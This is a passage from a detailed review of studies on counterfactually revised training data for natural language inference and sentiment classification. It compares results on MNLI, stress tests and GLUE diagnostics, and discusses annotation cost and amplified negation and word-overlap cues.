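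Editing the premise weakened the cues. In the baseline data, 231 of the 255 hypotheses containing "never" were contradictions. In the edited data, the link between negation and contradiction was largely gone. The word most strongly tied to a label was "years", and 135 of its 239 appearances were in neutral hypotheses. The table shows RoBERTa's results with only the hypothesis as input and with ordinary training on both sentences.

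| Measure | Written from scratch | Edited premise | Edited similar sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis only, same kind of data (%) | 57.9 | 40.4 | 45.1 |
| MNLI (%) | 81.5 | 79.8 | 82.6 |
| GLUE diagnostic set (correlation × 100) | 40.5 | 35.5 | 33.9 |
| Average on other tasks, RoBERTa | 72.2 | 69.6 | 70.3 |
| Average on other tasks, XLNet | 67.7 | 67.0 | 67.2 |

MNLI is an out-of-domain test here because the training premises came from Wikipedia. Editing the premise lowered MNLI accuracy by 1.7 points and editing a similar sentence raised it by 1.1, so editing had no consistent effect. Both editing methods did clearly worse on the GLUE diagnostic set, a collection of pairs that experts built to test particular kinds of reasoning.

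Hypothesis-only accuracy fell from 57.9 to 40.4 per cent, about as much as Kaushik and colleagues had found at matched size. Yet the model trained on those edited premises was less accurate on MNLI than the baseline. Removing a cue from the training data therefore does not guarantee better accuracy on other text. One reason may be that the cue still helps predict labels in MNLI.

The last two rows of the table show the main experiment. Bowman and colleagues first trained a model on one of the inference sets, then fine-tuned copies of it on the eight tasks of SuperGLUE, a benchmark that includes question answering, inference and word meaning. Without any inference training, RoBERTa averaged 67.3 and XLNet, a pretrained model of a different design, averaged 62.7. Training on any of the inference sets raised these averages, and the set written from scratch raised both the most. The annotators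 worked through the methods one after another and had received more feedback by the time they reached the later ones, so any benefit from this order should have gone to editing.

The size of the disadvantage is less certain than its direction. With XLNet, the editing methods trailed the baseline by only 0.5 and 0.7 points. With RoBERTa, the widest single-task gap was on the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of what pronouns refer to, where the baseline scored 76.9 and the editing methods 65.4 and 68.3. Bowman and colleagues say that few of their models beat chance on that task.

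### What an edit costs

The case for edits on BoolQ depends on edits being cheaper than new questions, and Khashabi and colleagues only guessed that a new question costs $0.60. If an edit does cost $0.20, the ratio of its cost to that of a new question stays at or below 0.6 as long as a new question costs at least $0.33, which leaves some room for error in the guess.

However, the assumption fits BoolQ itself badly. Its questions arose naturally, in "unprompted and unconstrained settings" (Clark, Lee and Chang, 2019), and nobody paid crowdworkers to think them up. A further example would cost only the work of finding a passage and answering the question. Khashabi and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation assumes workers write questions about a given passage, and that this does not hold where the questions already exist. Film reviews raise the same problem, because a site that publishes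 reviews with star ratings supplies both text and label, so an ordinary example costs almost nothing.

Editing did not save time, although Bowman and colleagues expected it to because it reduces typing. Annotators took three to four minutes per premise under all five methods. Both the baseline and the editing methods yield three pairs per premise, so a pair took roughly 60 to 80 seconds whether the annotator wrote the hypothesis or edited one, a time ratio close to 1. Using a whole paragraph as the premise made it almost three times as long but did not noticeably slow the annotators. They probably spent most of their time deciding what would be true, false or uncertain given the premise, which editing also requires.

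Other studies, including that of Kaushik and colleagues, report only the cost of edits. Huang and colleagues cite a project by Gardner and colleagues, which produced the expert-edited BoolQ questions. Researchers on that project took one to three minutes per edited example on most datasets, or 17 to 50 hours per thousand. Calculating a cost ratio would also require knowing how long the same people would have needed to write new examples.

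In these studies, only Bowman and colleagues timed the same annotators both editing and writing from scratch, so their estimate deserves more weight than an assumed price. But some annotators may have deleted the supplied text and started afresh, which would bring the two times closer together. Hypotheses in the baseline data were also only about ten words long, so editing could save little typing. Editing could still be much cheaper for long texts that would otherwise be written from scratch.

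For sentence pairs, Huang and colleagues assumed that editing an example takes about as long as writing a new one. If so, equally large sets of SNLI pairs cost the same to collect, and edits are worth paying for only if each one helps more than a new example would.

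## The 2020 test of revised SNLI on another corpus and on stress tests

Kaushik and colleagues had tested their inference models only on SNLI text, so nobody yet knew whether training on revised pairs improves accuracy on other text more than training on new pairs does. Huang and colleagues trained models on the same revised pairs and tested them on MNLI and on two collections of deliberately difficult examples. They published the results in November 2020 at a workshop for negative results in language processing.

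### Training sets and repeated runs

Huang and colleagues trained on three kinds of data:

- the augmented set of about 8.3k pairs, made up of 1,666 seeds and four revisions of each
- 8.3k ordinary pairs drawn at random from SNLI, in five separate samples
- the seeds alone, about 1.7k pairs

The augmented set is the same size as the SNLI samples, so comparing the two controls for the amount of training data. Comparing the augmented set with the seeds shows the effect of adding the revised examples. All the models were RoBERTa-base, the smaller of RoBERTa's two standard sizes. Kaushik and colleagues had fine-tuned BERT, so the 2020 experiment changed the pretrained model as well as the test corpus.

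Each round of training consisted of 20 runs with randomly chosen settings. The learning rate, which controls how far each correction moves the model's weights, took one of three values. The batch size, the number of pairs the model sees between corrections, was 32 or 64. The random starting state also varied. A run lasted at most 20 passes through the data and could stop earlier, depending on the model's results on the validation pairs for its own training set. Huang and colleagues then compared the median scores.

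Repeated runs are a real improvement on the single runs of 2019. *Relation-based Counterfactual Data Augmentation and Contrastive Learning* (2024), which used the same revised SNLI data, reports accuracy of 79.7 ± 0.9 per cent on SNLI and 58.5 ± 3.3 per cent on matched MNLI pairs for a plain RoBERTa-base model. With that much spread, a single run per training set could easily have ranked the sets wrongly.

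The MNLI test set is also large, with about 20,000 pairs, because Huang and colleagues pooled the matched and mismatched validation sets. The standard error of each accuracy score is therefore about a third of a percentage point.

More runs cannot remove all the uncertainty. There are five samples of ordinary SNLI but only one augmented set, built on one draw of seeds, and an unlucky draw would affect every run. The validation data differ too. *PairCFR* lists 200 seed pairs in the revised dataset's validation set. If Huang and colleagues used that set as released, they used 200 pairs to decide when to stop training the seed-only models. With that many pairs, an accuracy near 80 per cent has a standard error of almost three points. For the augmented models, four in five validation pairs would have been revisions, so training would have stopped at a point suited mainly to revised text.

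### Accuracy on MNLI

Models trained on the augmented data did better on MNLI than models trained on the seeds alone, but no better than models trained on the same number of ordinary SNLI pairs.

Quoting either result without the other would be misleading. The gain over the seeds shows that the revisions are useful, and a team that had only those 1,666 pairs would have been right to add them. But 6,664 more ordinary pairs would have been just as useful. The augmented models were not more accurate than those trained only on ordinary pairs, as they should have been if breaking spurious links made a revision more useful than an ordinary example outside SNLI.

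Huang and colleagues call the revisions "somewhat helpful" as an addition to the seeds. But the augmented set is five times as large as the seed set, so a model trained on it for the same number of passes receives up to five times as many weight updates. Some of the improvement could therefore come from longer training.

The MNLI result does not show a loss either. Huang and colleagues describe the two sets of 8.3k as giving similar performance. In the 2019 experiments, BERT scored about four points lower on ordinary SNLI pairs when trained on augmented data than when trained on the same amount of unrevised data. If RoBERTa lost about as much on SNLI, the disadvantage disappeared on MNLI. That would be modest evidence in favour of revision, because the augmented models would have lost accuracy only on the corpus whose cues they had partly unlearned. Huang and colleagues do not report accuracy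 on SNLI, so this remains a guess.

### Counting runs of words

Huang and colleagues counted the distinct *n*-grams in each training set to find out why the revisions helped at all. An *n*-gram is a run of *n* consecutive words, so "the man has no" is a 4-gram.

| Length of run | Ordinary SNLI (8.3k) | Augmented (8.3k) | Seeds (1.7k) | Augmented ÷ ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 6.2k | 4.8k | 3.5k | 77% |
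| 2 words | 30.4k | 21.6k | 13.0k | 71% |
| 3 words | 52.3k | 36.3k | 19.9k | 69% |
| 4 words | 60.2k | 42.5k | 21.5k | 71% |

The revisions roughly doubled the number of 4-grams, from 21.5k to 42.5k. Huang and colleagues suggest that the gain over the seeds may come from this greater variety, which any larger training set would bring.

By a rough estimate from the table, a revision added on average a little over half as many new 4-grams as an ordinary pair did. The 6,664 revisions added 21.0k new 4-grams. The seeds are a sample of SNLI, so another 1,666 ordinary pairs should contain about 21.5k. On that assumption, 6,664 further ordinary pairs added 38.7k.

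Even this probably overstates how much new content the revisions contain. Replacing one word in the middle of a sentence changes up to four 4-grams, even if the replacement already appears elsewhere in the dataset. Counting single words is a stricter measure. The revisions added 1.3k new words, and on the same assumption the ordinary pairs added 2.7k.

These counts are limited evidence because there are only three kinds of training set, and the number of examples, the number of *n*-grams and the amount of training all increased from the seeds to the augmented set. The counts fit the view that revisions help simply as extra data, but they would be the same if revisions had also taught the model something about which words matter.

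They also fail to predict the result at matched size. The ordinary samples contain 42 per cent more 4-grams than the augmented set, yet models trained on the two did about equally well on MNLI. Perhaps more variety in photo captions does little for a model tested on telephone calls and government documents. Or perhaps the lack of variety hurt the augmented models, and the edits made up for it by weakening some spurious link. The second explanation is the most favourable to revision that these results allow. It remains possible because the design matched the total number of pairs but let the number of source pairs differ by a factor of five.

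Researchers could easily narrow this gap using SNLI itself. A random sample of 8.3k pairs will seldom include the same caption twice, but they could instead draw about 2,800 captions and keep all three hypotheses for each. The resulting set would be as large as the augmented one and much closer to it in the number of captions. It would contain no edits, so if models trained on the augmented data were more accurate on MNLI than models trained on this set, the edits would be the most likely reason. Huang and colleagues did not make this comparison.

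The missing control matters less for a team deciding what data to collect than for the scientific claim that minimal edits teach a model which differences count. Captions are plentiful, so the team has no reason to use only a few, and if it paid for the augmented set, it would be paying for a narrow one.

### Six stress tests and four diagnostic categories

Naik and colleagues chose their stress tests after reading a sample of a strong MNLI model's mistakes. In 29 per cent of the mistakes, the model seemed to have relied on word overlap, predicting entailment when the two sentences shared many words and neutral when they shared few. In 13 per cent, a word such as "no" or "not" seemed to have led it to predict contradiction. They then wrote programs to produce large numbers of pairs with the same difficulties. The last column of the table gives the average accuracy of the six models they tested,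 using the matched genres where there is a choice. The same models averaged 70.5 per cent on unaltered MNLI pairs, and guessing would give 33 per cent.

| Set | Construction | Example | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonymy | Replace a word in a sentence with its antonym and pair the two versions | "I love the Cinderella story" / "I hate the Cinderella story" | 16.2 |
| Numerical reasoning | Take a sentence from an algebra problem and alter a quantity | 350 pounds of cement / "less than 750 pounds" | 28.7 |
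| Word overlap | Add "and true is true" to the hypothesis | "The country's history has been turbulent and true is true" | 53.3 |
| Negation | Add "and false is not true" to the hypothesis | "The country's history has been turbulent and false is not true" | 47.2 |
| Length mismatch | Add "and true is true" five times to the premise | The hypothesis stays as it was | 52.8 |
| Spelling error | Swap two letters of a hypothesis word, or replace one with its neighbour on the keyboard | "teh" for "the" | 61.6 |

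The antonymy and numerical sets test whether a model can reason about antonyms and numbers. Every antonymy pair is labelled a contradiction, although human judges agreed with that label for only 86 per cent of a sample. The models failed on these pairs mostly because the two sentences share nearly all their words, which led the models to predict entailment.

The three sets with added phrases test whether irrelevant words distract a model. The added phrases are always true, so every pair keeps its original label. *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020) applied these sets to models of the same family as BERT and RoBERTa. It describes the word overlap and length mismatch sets as making the premise and the hypothesis less similar in wording.

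Huang and colleagues also used the expert-built GLUE diagnostic set. *GLUE* (2018) sorts its pairs into four broad categories:

- lexical semantics, which concerns the meanings of words
- predicate-argument structure, which concerns how a sentence shows who did what to whom
- logic, which includes negation and words such as "all" and "some"
- knowledge, for pairs that require facts about the world or common sense

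The score is *R*₃, a correlation between the predicted and correct labels, extended to three classes. It is 1 when every answer is right and about 0 when the answers are no better than chance, so a model that always chooses the most common label scores about 0. The GLUE paper advises against comparing one model's scores across categories, because the choice of examples in each is somewhat arbitrary. It recommends comparing different models on the same category, as Huang and colleagues did.

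On most of these categories, training on the augmented data and training on ordinary SNLI samples gave similar results. Huang and colleagues point to no category in which the augmented data did better than an ordinary sample of equal size, and they discuss the negation set, where it did worse.

They also tried HANS, a test by McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, but set it aside. In HANS, the hypothesis uses only words from the premise but often does not follow from it. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not entail "The lawyer visited the doctor". The models' accuracy was consistently below 3 per cent. That figure must refer to the pairs without entailment, since half the pairs in HANS are entailments and a model that always predicted entailment would get 50 per cent overall. Because every model failed almost all the pairs without entailment, the test can't show whether one kind of training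 data is better than another.

Training data can improve accuracy on such examples, though. In *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* (2020), adding training examples with the subject and object inverted raised BERT's accuracy on a test of sensitivity to word order from 0.28 to 0.73. Its accuracy on the MNLI test set did not change, which shows that a model can become much less dependent on a shortcut without scoring higher on MNLI. The added examples targeted one known weakness, whereas Kaushik and colleagues let their editors change whatever flipped the label.

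### Why accuracy fell on the negation set

On the negation set, the augmented models did worse than the models trained on ordinary SNLI pairs and worse than those trained on the seeds alone. The second result is more informative because the augmented set contains all the seeds, so a shortage of source texts cannot explain it. Extra data would normally help, and the augmented models did beat the seed-only models on unaltered MNLI. The negation set consists of the same MNLI pairs with five words added, and there the ranking reversed. Something about the revisions made the models more sensitive to those five words.

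Huang and colleagues speculate that the revisions amplified a link between negation and contradiction already present in the seeds. This is plausible because, although premise revisions should weaken the link, hypothesis revisions can strengthen it, and "no" was among the words that editors most often inserted to make a contradiction. The overall effect depends on how often they inserted it. Joshi and He later analysed two crowdsourced datasets and concluded that augmentation may worsen spurious correlations already in the data.

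A low score on this set does not prove negation bias. Naik and colleagues expected their models to label more pairs as contradictions once the hypothesis contained a "not", but the models labelled more pairs as neutral instead, with no increase in contradictions. Naik and colleagues suspect that the added words made the hypothesis less like the premise, which may lead a model to predict neutral. Their averages support this, since adding "and true is true", which contains no negation, lowered accuracy by about 17 points, compared with about 23 for "and false is not true".

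The same thing may have happened to the augmented models. If the added length had lowered their accuracy, they should also have fallen behind on the word overlap set, where the added phrase is only one word shorter. Huang and colleagues mention no such loss. The words "false" and "not" are therefore the likelier cause, and of the two, editors would have had reason to insert "not". But accuracy doesn't show which wrong label a model chose, and Huang and colleagues don't report how often it was contradiction.

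The negation set has about 20,000 pairs, so chance in the choice of pairs cannot explain much. But the set is also narrow, because every pair ends in "and false is not true". Naik and colleagues retrained a Bi-LSTM on MNLI pairs that included this phrase, and it then scored 68.9 per cent on the negation set, almost as high as on ordinary pairs. When they changed the phrase to "green is not red", it scored 49.0 per cent. We may therefore not be able to generalize from results with one phrase, including the loss that Huang and colleagues found, to negation in general.

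Huang and colleagues write in their introduction that training on counterfactually augmented data yields "*less* robust models". This claim is broader than their evidence, since they tested ten categories and describe a loss in only one. In their conclusion they write more carefully that including such data *can* make models less robust. That claim is well supported, and it is enough to refute the assumption that adding revisions to a training set never does harm.

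### Does MNLI reward the cues that revision removes?

MNLI is a questionable test of a method for removing cues, because it shares many cues with SNLI. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) traces the cues in both corpora to the same labour-saving habits among crowdworkers. The negation cue is strong in MNLI too. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) used a training split of 206,175 MNLI pairs, of which 1,521 were entailments containing "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". If the three labels are about equally common, only about one entailment in 45 contains any of these words.

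Label cues in MNLI's hypotheses could have hidden a real benefit of training on the augmented data. A model trained on ordinary SNLI may get some MNLI pairs right only because the hypothesis alone indicates the label. A model trained on the augmented data relies less on the hypothesis and will miss some of those pairs. If it also compares the two sentences more carefully, it will get other pairs right that the first model misses. The two models could then have equal accuracy on MNLI, even though the augmented model would do better on text without such cues.

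If that were so, the augmented models should have done better wherever the cues were absent or misleading. The negation set tests this for one cue, and they did worse on it. They appear to have been more sensitive to negation words than the other models were, so ignoring those words does not explain their loss of accuracy on MNLI.

This does not show how much models relied on other cues. Gururangan and colleagues found that vague wording is also linked to particular labels, and a model could come to rely less on vagueness while relying more on negation. In the 2019 experiments, labels were harder to guess from the hypothesis alone in the augmented data, so the revisions must have weakened some cues. Most of the other stress tests cannot show whether this helped, because the word overlap, length mismatch and spelling sets use MNLI's own hypotheses with small alterations that leave any cues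 mostly intact.

The GLUE diagnostic set is more useful here because its sentences did not come from crowdworkers quickly inventing three hypotheses. Any hidden benefit of the augmented data should have appeared there, but in most categories the augmented and ordinary data again gave similar scores. This is probably the paper's best answer to the objection, but it is weak. Each category has only a few hundred pairs, so a difference of a few points could go unnoticed, and the pairs are hard for models trained on so little data.

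A more direct check would divide the MNLI pairs by whether a classifier given only the hypothesis labels them correctly. If the objection is right, the augmented models should do better than the ordinary ones on the pairs that this classifier gets wrong, and worse on the rest. Huang and colleagues report combined accuracy, which cannot show this pattern. Until someone makes that check, their MNLI result is good evidence that revised SNLI pairs offer no advantage on corpora collected the way MNLI was, but weaker evidence about text that was not written for a dataset.

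### Better suited to testing than to training

Huang and colleagues limit their conclusion to revisions collected through standard crowdsourcing, and they see no obvious value in paying for such revisions as training data "under current protocols". That judgment depends partly on their assumption that editing a pair takes about as long as writing a new one. They still recommend minimal edits for test sets.

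Gardner and colleagues had proposed this use earlier in 2020 under the name *contrast sets*. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) describes how experts who created a dataset modify its test examples so that the correct label changes. A model that scores well on the original examples but fails on the edited versions was not responding to the words that decide the label. The revised SNLI premises had already served this purpose in 2019, when they showed that BERT relied on the hypothesis.

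The features that make revisions poor training data do less harm in a test. It matters less that many examples come from few sources, because a test set does not have to supply a model with vocabulary or variety. The close similarity between an example and its edit is an advantage, because it narrows down the possible reasons for a wrong answer. A thousand edits can be enough for a useful test. Experts may also avoid the crowdworkers' habit of using "no", although the 2023 paper warns that involving experts can bias a dataset towards a limited range of linguistic phenomena.

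Huang and colleagues also suggest that expert guidance during crowdsourcing might make revisions better training data, if researchers can work out which shortcuts to target and which edits would counter them. They leave both questions to future work. Bowman and other researchers tested part of this idea in *Does Putting a Linguist in the Loop Improve NLU Data Collection?* (2021). While crowdworkers wrote inference pairs, a linguist looked for gaps and biases in the early data and added constraints to the task to correct them. In one version, workers could also talk to the linguists in a chatroom. Involving linguists made the data more reliably difficult than data collected in the usual way, without lowering its quality. But the researchers found no evidence that training on it improved accuracy outside the training domain, and the chatroom made no measurable difference. They did not test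 edits to labelled seeds, so experts who directed those edits might still do better.

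## The 2021–2022 study of training size, pretrained model and negation

Huang and colleagues compared revised and ordinary SNLI pairs using one pretrained model and one training-set size, about 8,300 examples. Joshi and He used the same revised pairs but varied the amount of training data, the pretrained model and the kind of edit. They also ran experiments on the edited BoolQ questions of Khashabi and colleagues. They posted the study in 2021, and it appeared in the proceedings of ACL, a computational linguistics conference, in May 2022.

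The study's main comparisons use training sets of about the same size, although the name "SNLI seed" can hide this. The comparison set with that name is an ordinary sample of SNLI about as large as the augmented set, not the seed examples without their revisions.

### A gain below about 2,000 examples

Joshi and He trained models on increasing amounts of augmented SNLI data and on equally large samples of ordinary SNLI, and tested them on MNLI. The augmented data gave higher accuracy only when the training sets had fewer than about 2,000 examples. Above that size, the accuracy of models trained on augmented data levelled off, and models trained on ordinary data overtook them.

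With training-set size held equal, the counterfactually revised pairs improved natural language inference accuracy on text from another corpus, which no earlier experiment with these pairs had found. This contradicts the common summary that the benefit disappears at equal size. The gain is also more impressive than it looks, because the augmented set draws on fewer source texts. In the experiments with 1,400 examples, the augmented set came from 700 seeds and the ordinary one from 1,400 separate pairs.

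Huang and colleagues found no gain at 8.3k, which fits this pattern because that size is about four times the point at which the advantage ended. They would have needed much smaller training sets to see a gain. Their seed-only models were trained on about 1.7k pairs, which is in the right range, but they compared these with models trained on the full augmented set, not on an augmented set of the same size.

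Training size was probably not the only thing that changed along the curve. There are only 1,666 training seeds, so a set with one revision per seed cannot exceed 3,332 examples, and any larger set has to include more than one revision of some seeds. As the augmented set grows, it therefore goes from having half as many source pairs as the comparison set to having a fifth as many. Joshi and He attribute the plateau to a lack of new kinds of edit, but a lack of new source pairs may have contributed. Collecting one revision for each of about 4,000 seeds and checking whether the curve still flattens could separate the two explanations.

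Revision had no such early advantage in the BoolQ experiment. The out-of-domain test was again a subset of MultiRC, scored this time by F1, which combines the share of a model's positive answers that are correct with the share of actual positives it finds. Joshi and He preferred F1 to accuracy because the two answers are not equally common in that test. Models trained on augmented and ordinary data did about equally well with about 1,000 training questions, but those trained on augmented data did worse when there was more training data.

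The equal scores at 1,000 questions may mean very little. In early trials, Joshi and He found that models trained only on edited BoolQ data did no better than guessing, so perhaps neither kind of data had taught the model the task at this size. The loss at larger sizes is more believable, since Khashabi and colleagues had also measured lower MultiRC accuracy with their full edited set than with a similar number of original questions. But it is less clear that adding edits makes a model worse. Khashabi and colleagues had seen accuracy rise as they added edits to a fixed 1,000 seeds, and their version of the MultiRC test had only 260 questions, so a handful of answers could change the trend.

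### Why the gain might run out

Joshi and He attribute the curves to incomplete edits, which teach a model to ignore the relevant features that editors leave unchanged. In their linear model, they measure a classifier's error by how far its predictions are from those of an ideal classifier, which uses every relevant feature and no spurious ones. Training on incomplete edits removes the weight on spurious features, which reduces this error, but it also removes the weight on the unchanged relevant features, which increases it. If those relevant features are more strongly related to the label than the spurious ones are, the classifier has a larger error than one trained on unedited data.

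This model assumes unlimited training data, so it cannot by itself explain why the advantage should end at 2,000 examples. To explain that, Joshi and He also assume that a larger ordinary sample keeps adding new relevant features, such as quantities, places or the order of events. A larger augmented set adds fewer new features if editors keep making the same few kinds of change.

To test the argument on real data, they used linguistic rules to sort the edits into six kinds. The percentages below are calculated from the number of examples they list for each kind.

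| Kind of edit | What the editor changed | Share in SNLI data | Share in BoolQ data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase replacement | Short phrases, leaving the sentence structure alone | 40% | 35% |
| Word replacement | A few words, for others of the same part of speech | 23% | 33% |
| Insertion | Added words or short phrases only | 21% | 10% |
| Deletion | Removed words or short phrases only | 8% | 1% |
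| Quantifier | Number words | 5% | 8% |
| Negation | A negating word | 3% | 13% |

They then trained RoBERTa on 700 SNLI seeds plus 700 edits of a single kind, and tested it on revised pairs of every kind together with their seeds. In the body of the paper, they compare these models with one trained on a single sample of 1,400 ordinary pairs. An appendix repeats the experiment with five different samples, so its results are the better guide. The average accuracies from the appendix, in per cent, are as follows.

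| Trained on (1,400 pairs) | Word | Phrase | Insertion | Deletion | Quantifier | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SNLI | 75.1 | 73.8 | 71.4 | 63.6 | 69.1 | 66.8 |
| Word replacements | 81.8 | 74.9 | 74.0 | 67.0 | 72.4 | 68.8 |
| Phrase replacements | 77.2 | 75.4 | 76.6 | 70.4 | 70.8 | 67.3 |
| Insertions | 71.1 | 71.7 | 79.0 | 68.8 | 68.2 | 57.8 |

The results for insertions fit the argument. A model trained on insertions did very well on other insertions but worse than the ordinary model on four of the five other kinds of edit. The largest loss was nine points, on negation edits, but that test has only 80 examples, so the loss amounts to about seven examples.

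The results for word and phrase replacement fit much less well. Models trained on either did at least slightly better than the ordinary model on every kind of edit, including those they had never seen. Joshi and He suggest that phrase replacement is a broad category that overlaps with others, which is reasonable but doesn't account for word replacement. The results in their main text are less favourable, with the ordinary model scoring highest on quantifier and negation edits. But those results rely on a single ordinary sample that was unusually good. It scored 67.8 per cent on all kinds of edit together, compared with an average of 64.9 for the five samples.

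The harm also largely disappeared when edits made up a small part of a bigger training set. With 7,000 SNLI examples, of which 700 were edits of one kind, no model scored more than 1.5 points below the ordinary model on any kind of edit. For BoolQ, Joshi and He replaced 683 of the 9,427 training questions with augmented data. Word and phrase replacements then improved accuracy on all five kinds of edit tested, while negation edits lowered it on two, by less than three points. All these tests use edited text, on which a model trained on any edits has an advantage, so they are weak evidence about accuracy on ordinary text from other sources.

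Joshi and He tested the variety of edits on MNLI in one experiment. They began with a training set whose edits were all insertions and added the other kinds one at a time, always keeping 700 seeds and 700 edits. MNLI accuracy rose as the number of kinds increased, and with all six it was higher than with 1,400 ordinary pairs. Since the size of the set and the split between seeds and edits stayed the same, the rise must come from which edits the set contained.

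The gain may not come from variety. The experiment started with insertions, the kind of edit that transferred worst, and each added kind reduced their number. Replacing insertions with better edits would raise accuracy even if variety itself had no effect. Starting from phrase replacements would have been a harder test. A different task does provide some support for variety, though. In *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022) studied the detection of sexism and hate speech and found that a diverse set of edits reduced unintended bias. The set combined edits directed at the concept the classifier had to detect with edits that were not.

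If the main limit is a lack of variety in the edits, paying the same kind of crowdworkers for more edits under the same instructions will not help much. Joshi and He propose blanking out different parts of a sentence, having a language model fill the gaps, and paying people only to label the results. Crowdworkers would then no longer choose what to change.

### BERT and RoBERTa

Kaushik and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, while Huang and colleagues used RoBERTa, so the change of model might explain why the later study found no benefit. Joshi and He tested both models on MNLI. The table gives mean accuracy over five runs, in per cent, with standard deviations.

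| Pretrained model | Ordinary SNLI | Augmented SNLI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 59.74 ± 0.29 | 60.18 ± 1.05 | +0.44 |
| RoBERTa | 73.77 ± 1.16 | 70.05 ± 1.15 | −3.72 |

For BERT, the difference is smaller than its standard error of about 0.5 points. For RoBERTa, the standard error is about 0.7 points, so variation between runs is very unlikely to explain the loss.

Joshi and He do not state the training size for this comparison, but they most likely used all or nearly all of the augmented data, which would put it close to the 8.3k of Huang and colleagues. With 1,400 examples and every kind of edit, augmented data beat ordinary data on MNLI. A loss of almost four points with RoBERTa fits the part of the learning curve well beyond 2,000 examples.

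If so, the switch to RoBERTa did not remove a benefit, because BERT did not gain from the augmented data on MNLI either. Kaushik and colleagues would probably have found no improvement if they had tested their inference models on MNLI in 2019. Whether the revised data lowers accuracy does depend on the model.

The authors expected stronger pretrained models to benefit less, because such models can already learn from relevant features that are rare in ordinary examples. That explains the lack of a gain, but explaining a loss also requires the incomplete-edit argument. RoBERTa may learn from features in ordinary pairs that it learns to neglect when trained on augmented data, while BERT would not have learned much from them in either case. Consistent with this, replacing BERT with RoBERTa added 14 points with ordinary data but only 10 with augmented data. Two models are too few to establish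 a trend, however, and the gain below 2,000 examples shows that a strong model can still benefit from edits when it has little else to learn from.

It is harder to explain why RoBERTa lost almost four points here when Huang and colleagues found similar performance. There are at least four differences between the experiments that could matter:

- Huang and colleagues drew five samples of ordinary SNLI. The standard deviations in the later study may reflect only different random starts on one sample, and in the 1,400-pair experiments its main sample was about three points better than average on edited text. A sample of 8.3k should vary less, but a lucky draw could still account for part of the gap.
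- They allowed up to 20 passes through the training data, and Joshi and He allowed at most 10. Augmented data contains many nearly identical pairs with different labels, and a model may need longer to learn to tell them apart.
- They searched over learning rates and batch sizes separately for each kind of training data and reported medians. If augmented data needs different settings from ordinary data, a less thorough search could put it at a disadvantage.
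- They used the base size of RoBERTa, and the later paper does not name the size it used.

The first two seem most likely to me, but nobody has rerun the comparison with these differences removed. For now, the fair summary for RoBERTa at this scale is between no effect and a loss of about four points. Neither study's results are compatible with a gain of any size.

### Negation and word overlap

Huang and colleagues had guessed from the negation stress test that the revisions had strengthened the link between negation and contradiction. Joshi and He checked this in the training data. They took the examples whose hypothesis contains "no", "not" or "n't" and compared the distribution of the three labels in the seed data and the augmented data. Contradictions made up a larger share of these examples in the augmented data, so the revisions had strengthened a cue they were supposed to weaken.

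This can happen even though premise revisions place each seed hypothesis once under every label, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 30 seed hypotheses contain a negation word and 18 of them, or 60 per cent, are contradictions. With two premise revisions of each, there are 90 pairs, 30 under each label, and the share of contradictions falls to a third. Now suppose editors who revise other hypotheses insert "not" 60 times to create a contradiction. Then 90 of 150 pairs are contradictions, which brings the share back to 60 per cent, and every further "not" makes the cue stronger than it was in the seeds. The dataset has about 1,110 seeds that are not contradictions, and editors rewrote the hypothesis of each one to make it a contradiction. Using "not" in about one in 18 of those edits would be enough to reach 60.

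The count may also leave out some premise revisions. The six kinds of edit add up to 6,896 SNLI examples. Half of these are seeds, which leaves about 3,450 edits, roughly half the number in the full training set. In the example about the children eating, both edits change the hypothesis. If Joshi and He counted mainly hypothesis revisions, their figures would overstate how strong the cue is in the whole dataset.

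They next tested whether models had learned the stronger cue. The augmented and ordinary training sets were the same size. Each test example had a negation word in its hypothesis, but its correct label was not contradiction. Accuracies are in per cent, with standard deviations.

| Test examples | Ordinary SNLI | Augmented SNLI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation stress test | 57.51 ± 4.63 | 49.58 ± 1.47 | −7.93 |
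| MNLI pairs with negation | 63.26 ± 3.83 | 55.66 ± 4.24 | −7.60 |

The second row is more valuable because crowdworkers wrote the negation in the MNLI pairs as part of normal sentences, whereas the stress test uses a single odd phrase. The loss on the MNLI pairs was almost as large.

Some of the loss may not come from negation. RoBERTa was almost four points less accurate on MNLI as a whole after training on augmented data, so it would probably have lost some accuracy on these pairs anyway. Testing the same models on MNLI pairs without negation words would show how much of the loss is specific to negation. Still, the case for strengthened negation bias in this dataset is fairly good, because the label counts, both tests and the earlier stress-test result all support it. The evidence is limited to one dataset, since both studies trained on the revisions that Kaushik and colleagues collected,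 and different editors or instructions might avoid the problem.

Joshi and He found a similar change in word overlap. They counted an example as having high overlap if more than 90 per cent of the words in its hypothesis also appeared in the premise. Entailment made up a larger share of these examples in the augmented data than in an ordinary SNLI sample of the same size. The instruction to make small edits may encourage this. If the premise describes a man running and the hypothesis describes him sleeping, the quickest way to produce an entailment is to replace "sleeping" with "running", which copies a word from the premise.

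Joshi and He used HANS, the test built around word overlap, to check whether this stronger link made the models less accurate. The models scored below 10 per cent after either kind of training, too low for the test to reveal any further harm, so the answer is unknown.

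## Sentiment classification, where gains were reported at matched size

Huang and colleagues, and Joshi and He, tested revised sentence pairs and questions, so their results do not settle whether training on revised film reviews helps more than training on ordinary ones. The 2019 study had found gains on Amazon, Twitter and Yelp text when the training sets were the same size. Three later studies trained on the same revised reviews and compared the results with training on equally large sets of ordinary data. Each found a gain on some text other than film reviews. The closest to a null result was a RoBERTa model that gained nothing on Yelp. None of the three studies ran the comparison with a newer model than RoBERTa. None collected new edits, so any quirk of the 1,707 original training reviews or of their editors would affect all three.

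### The comparison on balanced test sets

In their follow-up study, Kaushik and colleagues gave each test set equal numbers of positive and negative texts. They also added training sets revised by computer programs. The table shows percentage accuracy for the support vector machine (SVM), which ignores word order, and for BERT. The last column gives the worst and best results from four such programs.

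| Test text | Classifier | Seeds only (1.7k) | Ordinary reviews (3.4k) | Seeds + human revisions (3.4k) | Seeds + machine revisions (3.4k) |
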